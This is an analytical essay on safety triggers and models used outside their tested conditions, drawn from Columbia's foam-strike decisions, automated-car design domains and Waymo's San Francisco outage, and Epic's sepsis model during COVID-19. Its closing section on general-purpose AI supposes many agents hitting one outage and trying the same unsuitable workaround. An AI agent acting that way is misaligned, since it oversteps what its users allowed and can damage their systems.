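At the launch review for STS-113, the tank project argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of another foam loss had not changed. It also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the probability of no foam loss from the ramps at 99%. The office based that figure on 61 flights, left out three earlier losses, and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. The 99% presumably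 came from one loss among 122 ramps, a rate of 0.8%. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including the one on Columbia's last flight, in the 72 flights with usable pictures, a rate of about 10%.

NASA's head of safety questioned the project's reasoning, and the reviewers changed "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They then approved the launch without changing the tank.

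### The Crater analysis

The day after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, photo analysts saw in images of the launch that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing. United Space Alliance classified the strike as out-of-family, but the engineers who gathered to study it worked as a "Debris Assessment Team" and never became a Tiger Team. They had a deadline of January 24 and almost no direction from program managers.

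To estimate the damage, they used Crater, an equation that engineers had first developed in 1966 for the impact of tiny meteoroids and later adapted to the shuttle's tiles. It gives the depth *p* to which debris will penetrate a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*ₚ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*ₜ^(1/4) × *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

*L*, *d* and *ρ*ₚ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S*ₜ and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

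Those experiments used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia had an estimated volume of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Its speed and density were within the equation's range, but the analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches, and the equation was valid only for diameters from 0.4 to 2 inches. With everything else equal, the predicted depth for the cylinder in the analysis (6 inches across, 20 inches long) is about eleven times that for the longest test cylinder (3/8 inch across, 3 inches long). No experiment had shown whether tiles behave as the equation predicts when hit by pieces that large.

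Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile. This would have exposed the orbiter's aluminum frame to the heat of re-entry, which might have burned through it. The team discounted the result for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had overestimated the depth of damage, so engineers regarded it as conservative. The equation also ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

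The first reason is weaker than the second, because a model that overestimates damage from small pieces may underestimate damage from large ones. The second has some physical basis, though nobody had tested the layer against debris this large. Because the debris was outside the tested range, the engineers should have allowed for both more and less damage than the model predicted, but they adjusted the prediction only toward less. Their conclusion about the tiles may still have been right, since the fatal hole was not in the tiles.

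The damage was in the reinforced carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. The team had a similar formula for these panels, based on 1984 tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not get through at that angle because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

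The team warned the manager who received its findings that the foam was far larger than anything in the test data. An hour later he summarized the work for the mission's senior managers. He said the debris's size, impact location and angle were uncertain, but did not mention that Crater was being used far outside its tested range. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

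Better pictures could have settled the question. Engineers and contractors made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit, and taking them would have required military help. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the effort after the managers she asked said they had no "requirement" for images. She later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted them, but she had never asked the team. The engineers would have had to show that the wing was in danger to get the pictures, and they could not show this without them. NASA later judged that if managers had confirmed catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

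### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, calls the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen "normalization of deviance". On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the boosters, and managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were good enough. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that erosion "was a clue that something was wrong". The Board saw the same pattern in the history of foam strikes.

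The records from 1983 to 1997 fit Vaughan's idea well. NASA's reasons for closing anomalies became weaker, and the record of past damage gradually replaced the specification as the standard.

The idea explains less about STS-112. Managers who had only become used to foam would probably have opened another anomaly and closed it with little justification. Instead, they declined to open one when doing so could have delayed the next launch. Schedule pressure explains this better, although years of accepting foam probably made the decision easier to defend.

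Not everyone at NASA had come to see foam as harmless. During Columbia's flight, Ham asked whether managers could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, said no and reminded her that program reviews had repeatedly found that debris could cause a catastrophe. A day earlier, Ham had written that the rationale for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is". NASA had come to treat its way of classifying and closing foam problems as normal, and kept using it even when people doubted the reasons behind it.

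### The managers' reasons

The managers were under pressure to keep flying. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, and feared losing political support for the station's growth if it missed the date. Meeting it required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would also have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit. Senior managers denied there was undue pressure, while many employees reported it. The Board agreed with the employees, but wrote only that the schedule "may well have" influenced how managers handled the two foam strikes.

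The managers could also point to many earlier departures that had done no lasting harm. Debris had damaged the orbiter on every flight, so grounding the fleet after each strike would have ended the program. But a significance test could have singled out large pieces of foam from the ramp. NASA had noticed only four of those in 19 years, few enough to review each one fully. The main drawback of a review was that it would delay the next launch, and the managers who classified the foam loss were also responsible for the schedule.

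A 1990 risk study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck offered some support for flying. They estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000 and that debris accounted for about 40% of that risk, which implies one loss to debris in 2,500 missions. Their estimate covered the tiles but not the panels that failed on Columbia. They also found that 15% of the tile area accounted for about 85% of the risk, so the danger of a strike depended heavily on where the debris hit, and a record of safe landings did not reflect that.

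### How much past survival shows

Suppose each loss of foam from the ramp had a one-in-five chance of destroying the orbiter. There would still have been a 41% chance that the orbiters survived all four losses NASA knew about by October 2002 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The clean record was therefore little help in telling a very dangerous fault from a harmless one. The 112 flights also provided little evidence about what a large piece of foam would do to a wing, because on most of them no large piece is known to have come off the ramp.

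The safe landings after debris strikes also varied in how much they showed about the danger. On STS-112 the foam hit a booster, so the flight did not test the orbiter's heat shield. On STS-27R in 1988, debris from a booster knocked off a tile that happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. The commander later said that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. If NASA had tracked how close each flight came to disaster, and not just whether it landed safely, this one would have been a serious warning.

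A significance test should therefore give past survival little weight unless the earlier cases were numerous, similar and at least as severe as the new one. It is better to check, as the nuclear test does, whether the departure removes something the safety analysis relies on, because the answer does not become more favorable with each uneventful year. For foam, this would have meant asking how large a piece could hit the wing and how much force the panels could withstand.

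A trigger should also require someone to revise the analysis when an anomaly contradicts it. NASA had procedures for updating its hazard analyses after a design change but not after an anomaly, so the official debris analysis did not change after STS-112. The review must also be complete before the next exposure to the hazard, and nobody should be able to move that deadline to suit a product schedule. Even after the accident, according to a critique of NASA's return to flight published by SpaceRef, the agency committed to an early launch date when it should first have worked out the physics of foam loss.

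## Automated cars that leave their design conditions

NASA had a written limit for debris strikes, but over time its managers stopped holding flights to it. Makers of automated cars build such limits into the vehicle's software. While the car drives itself, the software keeps checking whether the road, the weather and other listed conditions are ones the engineers designed for. If they are not, the car asks a person to take over or stops.

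The method works best when one car at a time meets a condition that someone listed in advance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many driverless taxis requested remote help at once, and delays in answering those requests added to the congestion.

### How engineers write down a domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Under J3016, a domain can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic characteristics to be present or absent. Guidance for the newest UN rules uses a shorter version of this definition, according to the entry *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs,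 a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Each automated driving feature has its own domain, so a car's motorway system and its parking system can have different ones.

The table shows what a short domain for a motorway system might look like. The values are invented.

| Dimension | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a barrier between directions | Position on a stored map, confirmed by cameras |
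| Speed | Up to 110 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | No more than 5 mm an hour | Rain sensor on the windshield |
| Visibility | At least 200 meters | Distance at which cameras still detect lane markings |
| Light | Day or night, but no low sun straight ahead | Time, position and camera glare |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because the car cannot apply a limit it has no way to measure, such as "no heavy rain". In a working draft on automated urban shuttles, the European Commission (2021) asked for a maximum rainfall "according to an official definition", a maximum depth of standing water, and limits on wind, brightness and temperature.

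A domain can also be wider than the conditions the manufacturer tested. Four levels of each of the five dimensions in the table give 1,024 combinations, and a tester will probably run only some of them. The software will still treat 5 mm of rain, at night, at 110 km/h as inside the domain, even if nobody tested the three together. A regulator who wants the domain to reflect what the safety evaluation covered therefore has to ask which combinations the manufacturer tested and why it expects the others to be safe.

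### What happens at the edge under Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes most international vehicle rules. One of these rules, *UN Regulation No. 157*, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else, though the driver must stay ready to take over. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal-risk maneuvers (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

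When the system nears or leaves its domain, the regulation requires this sequence:

1. The system detects that it needs to hand over. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit on the route, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before the limit if the driver did nothing. If the limit comes as a surprise, as with roadworks or sudden bad weather, the system must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
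2. The system issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take control, and keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. UNECE also requires the car to suspend any built-in screen that the driver was using for other activities.
3. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimal-risk maneuver. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request, but it may start at once if there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared.

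A car at 130 km/h covers about 361 meters in ten seconds and another 163 meters while braking at that rate, so it travels more than half a kilometer between the request and the stop. A map can give that much warning of a motorway exit, but a fog bank may be much closer, and the car will then drive outside its domain for most of that distance. Engineers can reduce the problem by setting the alert to trigger before the system reaches its true limit. If the system needs 200 meters of visibility, for example, it could request a handover when visibility drops to 300. Any condition-based trigger similarly has to fire earlier when the response is slower.

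The maneuver reduces risk but does not remove it, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The sequence also protects only the people in and around that one car, and it does not require anyone to revisit the safety analysis. To do that, someone has to collect records from many cars and check whether the domain was right.

### The 2026 rules for driverless systems

On June 24, 2026, the UNECE forum adopted rules for any system that performs the whole driving task, including systems with no backup driver. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice, adopting identical rules under two international agreements. Under the older agreement, member countries recognize each other's approvals of vehicle types. Under the newer one, which includes the United States, each country decides how to put the rules into its own law.

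The version for the older agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them do.

The draft rules set few numerical requirements. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, manufacturers must describe the domain, including its geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users. They must also run an audited safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The draft states that the system "shall not cause a collision" but sets no measurable performance standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records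 a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

Manufacturers' work after a vehicle goes on sale therefore matters more than it would under a fixed test. They must monitor their systems in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities, and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. Each vehicle must also store safety-related data in a standard format, protected against tampering. UN News (2026) describes the aim as assessing how automated vehicles perform on the road.

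In April 2026 the drafters were still working out which occurrences to report, and were preparing examples and metrics for operation outside the domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a status note on the guidance. Such a report would be a condition-based trigger, and it would need a significance test, because leaving the domain is often routine. For example, a car may encounter heavy rain, request a handover and get one, as its designers intended. Significant cases would include a car that drives on through the rain without detecting it, or a fleet that leaves its domain ten times as often as the safety case assumed.

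A later proposal for the guidance would define a reportable performance problem inside the domain as one that presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variation. It would also delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall limits on exposure to hazards. This could spare regulators many minor reports, much as the NRC's revisions did. But manufacturers would have less reason to report a shrinking safety margin, which is one of the few warnings available before a crash.

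Even the basic sequence of steps for a driverless vehicle reaching the limits of its design conditions is not fully settled. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle-security company, explains that the rules separate features that need a person ready to take over from features that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom set out three options for what a driverless vehicle, which has no such person to call on, should record after it leaves its design conditions. The paper also raised questions about when the system should switch off and what the manufacturer should report after a stop.

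The Netherlands has proposed regulating the AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's own processes, such as change control and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to re-approve each update to a model. However, regulators would depend more heavily on monitoring to discover that an update had made a car less safe.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

The UN rules did not apply to the taxis in San Francisco, and the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving. NHTSA, the national road-safety agency, proposed a voluntary framework in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025).

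On Saturday, December 20, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point (Mijares Torres, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, was running a driverless taxi service there. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze in the middle of rides and videos of several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

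Early reports treated this as a failure to understand dead traffic lights. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo’s robotaxis lose their way as San Francisco traffic lights go blank* (2025) called the problem a major flaw in how the vehicles navigate and said they "simply shut down" when they approached the lights. Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave a different explanation. The company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car sometimes also requests a remote check that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages.

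This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and their requests for confirmation spiked and backed up. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to congestion on already overloaded streets. City officials were urging residents to stay off the roads so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo suspended the service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

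Waymo's account fits the videos better than the idea that the cars could not handle dark signals at all. The figure of 7,000 is presumably a total for the whole fleet, since San Francisco has far fewer intersections with signals. But it includes only successful crossings. At a 98% success rate, there would also have been about 143 failures, enough to block many intersections. Waymo did not publish the number of failed crossings or requests, or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot tell how close the system came to handling the outage.

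In a commentary on the outage, Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. A car can block another even when its own decision to stop is reasonable.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to adapt the confirmation checks to the size of its fleet, revise its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews. Smart Cities Dive reported on January 5, 2026, that Waymo was rolling out the software update across its fleet. The change to the checks is more valuable than the outage information, which helps mainly with power cuts, because an earthquake, a flood or a mobile network failure could produce a similar spike of requests without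 a power cut.

Regulators have since taken up remote support, but so far only in proposals and guidance. Another British paper from October 2026 suggests possible UN requirements for how a vehicle should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The cars waiting in San Francisco were in much the same situation. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and its list of possible chapters includes remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews. The agency will take comments until July 31, 2027, so final guidance is still some time away.

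### Conditions that nobody listed

Each dark traffic signal in San Francisco was a condition Waymo had planned for. A monitor that checked one car at a time might have found nothing unusual at any intersection except the signal outage. The change was in the number of simultaneous requests for help across the whole service, which a design domain that lists only road, weather and light conditions does not cover.

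Domains in general have this weakness, because software can check only the conditions that someone wrote down and gave it a way to measure. The UN rules require manufacturers to describe roads, weather and traffic because long experience of driving suggests that these matter. That experience is less useful for identifying conditions that arise only with large driverless fleets, such as dependence on a shared pool of remote staff.

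Adding "power cut" to the list of conditions afterwards is worthwhile, but it only prepares the fleet for another power cut. A better addition would be a measure that rises whatever the cause, such as the average wait for a remote answer. If an operator normally answers within ten seconds and has tested its service with waits of up to a minute, an alert at thirty seconds would fire in a power cut, an earthquake or a staff shortage, even if none of these were listed. The operator would then have time to send fewer cars into the affected area, even without knowing the cause. Such measures miss failures that cause no visible strain, so the list is still needed.

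### One event, many cars

The backlog also shows why the average number of requests is a poor guide to how much help a fleet needs. Requests spread out over the day when cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut causes the same problem for many cars at once, so their requests arrive together.

Suppose 300 cars are driving in one part of a city, and each normally asks remote staff for confirmation once every 100 minutes. The staff receive 3 requests a minute and can answer 30, so they appear to have ten times the capacity they need. Then the lights go out, and each car asks after every five minutes of driving. Requests initially arrive at 60 a minute, twice what the staff can answer, and the queue grows.

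The queue stops growing when 150 cars are waiting, because the 150 still moving make 30 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. Half the cars are then standing still, each for about five minutes at a time. These numbers are invented, and the real situation would be worse because stopped cars also block moving ones.

Doubling the staff would nearly clear this queue, but the staff would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper. The operator could let cars proceed without confirmation at simple intersections, answer one question for a whole group of cars, or withdraw some cars early. The first option reduces safety, since the checks exist to catch mistakes, so an operator should test which checks it can safely drop before an emergency.

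Reporting duties face the same problem. If every car that left its design conditions produced a separate report, a regulator could receive hundreds of alerts about one power cut, which would bury unrelated problems from the same day. Grouping them into a single event would keep the number of alerts manageable, provided the report also stated how many cars were involved, which was the most important fact about the San Francisco case.

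### How far the idea carries over to general-purpose models

A car has one task, and its domain limits the surroundings in which it performs it. A general-purpose AI model might draft a contract, repair software and answer a medical question in the same hour, and its developer does not list all these uses in advance.

This difference is smaller than it appears, because a car's domain does not list every situation the car may meet either. City streets keep producing new situations, and the domain limits only a few factors that make driving harder. A developer could likewise limit an AI agent's permissions or the length of its unattended runs. In the developer's own products, logs can record both more reliably than a windshield sensor measures rain.

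Engineers can define a car's domain, the roads and weather they designed it for, without understanding how the system reaches its decisions. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from perception to steering decisions. In a paper for the October 2026 UN meeting, Japan warned that the workings of such systems are hard to see and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. After a failure in heavy rain, it is hard for engineers to decide whether the domain's limit was wrong or the model has a deeper fault.

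The comparison with cars is much weaker for the subject of a request. Rainfall has a scale, so engineers have some reason to expect driving in 6 mm of rain an hour to be slightly harder than driving in 5. Requests to a model have no such scale, and the same question about a drug dose may come from a nurse or a worried parent. A developer can use a classifier to sort requests by subject and likely user, but the classifier is itself a model and may fail on unfamiliar requests, which are the ones the developer most needs it to identify.

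AI systems also have no general equivalent of pulling over. Stopping a chatbot in mid-answer usually does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them missing or duplicated. The developer would have to design a safe stopping point for each kind of task, such as having the agent keep the old records until it has checked the new ones. Refusals would also limit a model more than a car, because a car that won't drive itself in snow is still useful for most of the year, while a model that refused every unlisted request would lose much of what customers pay for.

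The idea therefore carries over well to an agent's permissions and working conditions, and to products with a narrow purpose. For open-ended conversation, it is better to have people examine a sample of an unfamiliar use, and to restrict the use only if they find a danger.

The fleet problem carries over more directly. Thousands of customers may run agents on the same version of a model. If a widely used software service goes offline, many agents could hit the same error within a minute and try the same unsuitable workaround. Unlike Waymo, the developer can pause its agents centrally without leaving cars in the street. It also has to decide who answers the agents' requests for permission. Requests sent to the developer's staff can back up, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. Sending them to each customer spreads the load, but a customer in a hurry may approve the workaround without reading it.

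## A hospital sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed that something had changed with a model for predicting sepsis. The main sign was a jump in the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within weeks. Later research has not established how much of the jump came from the model's errors and how much from sicker patients.

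### How the model produced an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

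The model was a regression with fixed coefficients, so the weight it gave each item of patient data never changed. It used data from the patient's electronic record, including any antibiotics, which are an awkward input because a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection.

The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. University of Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score, from 0 to 100, is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan alerted staff when an inpatient's score reached 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, about 94 of every 100 alerts at a score of exactly 6 would be false. Hospitals accepted this because missing sepsis is much worse than checking a patient who turns out not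 to have it.

### The pause at Michigan

The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and Singh says the level "felt untenable". Some industries set numerical limits on alarms for operators, but the nurses did not specify how many alerts were too many.

The decision fell to the hospital's clinical AI committee. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. They argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested bacterial sepsis could now be a symptom of COVID-19, but the model's weights had not changed.

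Michigan had two parts of a complete trigger, a decision-maker and an action. The committee could switch off the alerts without waiting for Epic or a regulator. But the trigger had no numerical bound, and it depended on nurses finding time to complain during the first wave of the pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such complaints easy to file and telling whoever files one what happened next.

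Their letter does not explain what the committee would need to see before turning the alerts back on. The hospital was using the original model's alerts again before it changed to a newer version in late 2024.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

The same rise occurred at other hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores at four health systems from November 3, 2019, to April 25, 2020. They aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and used the same alert rule at every hospital, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for selected weeks.

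| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had risen, but the total number of alerts had not. A monitor that counted only alerts would have missed this early sign because the number of patients was falling.

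Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so many of the missing patients were relatively healthy. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert even if nothing else changed, but it can explain only part of the increase. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the 6,634 who remained would have had the same 953 alerts as before, or about 14%. The actual share was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day had some other cause, either sicker new patients or more errors by the model.

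The pattern was clearest in large hospitals, and small ones varied more. A single alert-rate limit for all 24 hospitals would therefore have suited some of them poorly.

Wong and colleagues published these figures in November 2021, 19 months after Michigan's pause. If hospitals that paused the model had been required to notify Epic or a regulator within days, other hospitals could have checked their own alerts during the first wave.

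### The model's accuracy before and since

The model performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 adults at Michigan who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these hospitalizations.

Models like this are usually evaluated by their area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

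Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. The Michigan researchers combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Their definition is closer to what a nurse needs to know, although any definition of sepsis can be disputed.

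A trigger that compares the current alert rate with the previous year's would not have revealed this problem, because the model was already inaccurate then. NASA's comparison of foam damage with earlier flights had the same weakness. A hospital needs to test a model on its own patients before using the model's past behavior as a baseline.

The validation also suggests that the pause did little harm. The model flagged about 153 hospitalizations a week during the study period. Only about four of these involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert was most likely to help. These figures make it easier to defend turning off alerts that were overwhelming the nurses. However, the figures may have been different in April 2020, and the committee did not yet have the published study.

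These results are for the first version of the model. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version in live use on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, while the first version ran silently on the same patients.

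| Result across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, though Michigan's results were at the bottom of both of the new ranges. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

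The study may also somewhat overstate the performance of both versions. It counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

Training on local patients should make the model fit a hospital's usual conditions better, but it doesn't protect against a sudden change. A model trained on a hospital's 2019 patients would still have been used on patients with a new disease in 2020.

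### Sicker patients or a worse model

In July 2021, Finlayson and colleagues treated the surge in alerts at Michigan as a failure of the model. Four months later, Wong and colleagues wrote more cautiously that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but that sicker patients could have too. They had not measured the model's accuracy. Singh co-wrote both papers. The second account is safer because no published count shows how many of the extra alerts were false.

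Invented numbers for 100 patients show why the alert rate cannot settle the question:

| | Before | Five times as much sepsis, same accuracy | Same amount of sepsis, more false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5 | 27 | 5 |
| Correct alerts | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| False alerts | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Total alerts | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 11 | 2 |

In both of the right-hand columns, alerts rise from 9 to 21. If the rise comes from more sepsis, three-quarters of the alerts are correct, so the hospital should keep them and find more staff. If the extra alerts are false, only one in seven alerts is correct, and pausing them is reasonable. In 2020, both probably happened. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of them were very ill. But the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on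 hospital factors* reports that the model tends to do worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who have several illnesses. A sicker population can therefore increase the number of correct alerts while making the model less accurate.

Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and that this response may not suit COVID-19 patients. An alert could correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. For a hospital, this departure from the tested conditions would matter for safety even if the model's accuracy had not changed.

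To tell the explanations apart, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients. The most direct method is for clinicians to review a sample of records, some with alerts and some without, to see how many alerts were false and how many cases the model missed. The hospital can also check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the patients with a score of 10 develop sepsis. Comparing alert rates in patients with and without COVID-19 would help too. If the rate had risen only among those with the virus, the next step would be to review their records.

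A small change in the alert rate can also hide a larger loss of accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model produced seven more false positives and missed one more case than in the earlier period. It therefore flagged only six more patients per 100, although it made eight more errors.

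Outcome data can also be unreliable. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after the US government changed its billing codes. A hospital that judged its model by those codes would have seen a sudden drop in accuracy even though neither the patients nor the software had changed. The supplement also describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that became less accurate when a hospital switched record-keeping software, because the new system stored the same measurements slightly differently. Checking the model's inputs would reveal that kind of fault sooner than waiting for outcomes.

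Outcomes also take days to collect and review, while the alert rate is available at once. The hospital can therefore use the rate to start a review, but outcomes are a better basis for its conclusion. While alerts are paused, the hospital can keep calculating scores without showing them to staff and compare them with patients' outcomes. This also keeps alerts from influencing the treatment that researchers later use to define sepsis.

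### Changes agreed in advance

If a review finds that the model no longer fits the patients, the lasting remedy is usually to retrain it. For software that counts as a medical device, retraining may need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a slow approval can leave an outdated model in use. A predetermined change control plan is meant to shorten the delay. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan when it first reviews the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

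The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

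| Part | Example for a sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain once a year on the hospital's recent patients, using the same inputs |
| Method for developing, testing and introducing them | Test on 10,000 later hospitalizations; release only if the model catches 60% of cases and at least 20% of its alerts are correct |
| Assessment of their impact | Weigh the better fit against the risk of doing worse for small groups, such as cancer patients, and explain how the tests would detect this |

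The plan works like a change-based trigger, but with some of the decisions made in advance. The owner of a nuclear plant checks each new change against eight general criteria, whereas the device maker gets specific changes approved before making them. The maker also has to commit to a pass mark before it has a new version it wants to sell, which makes the standard harder to relax later.

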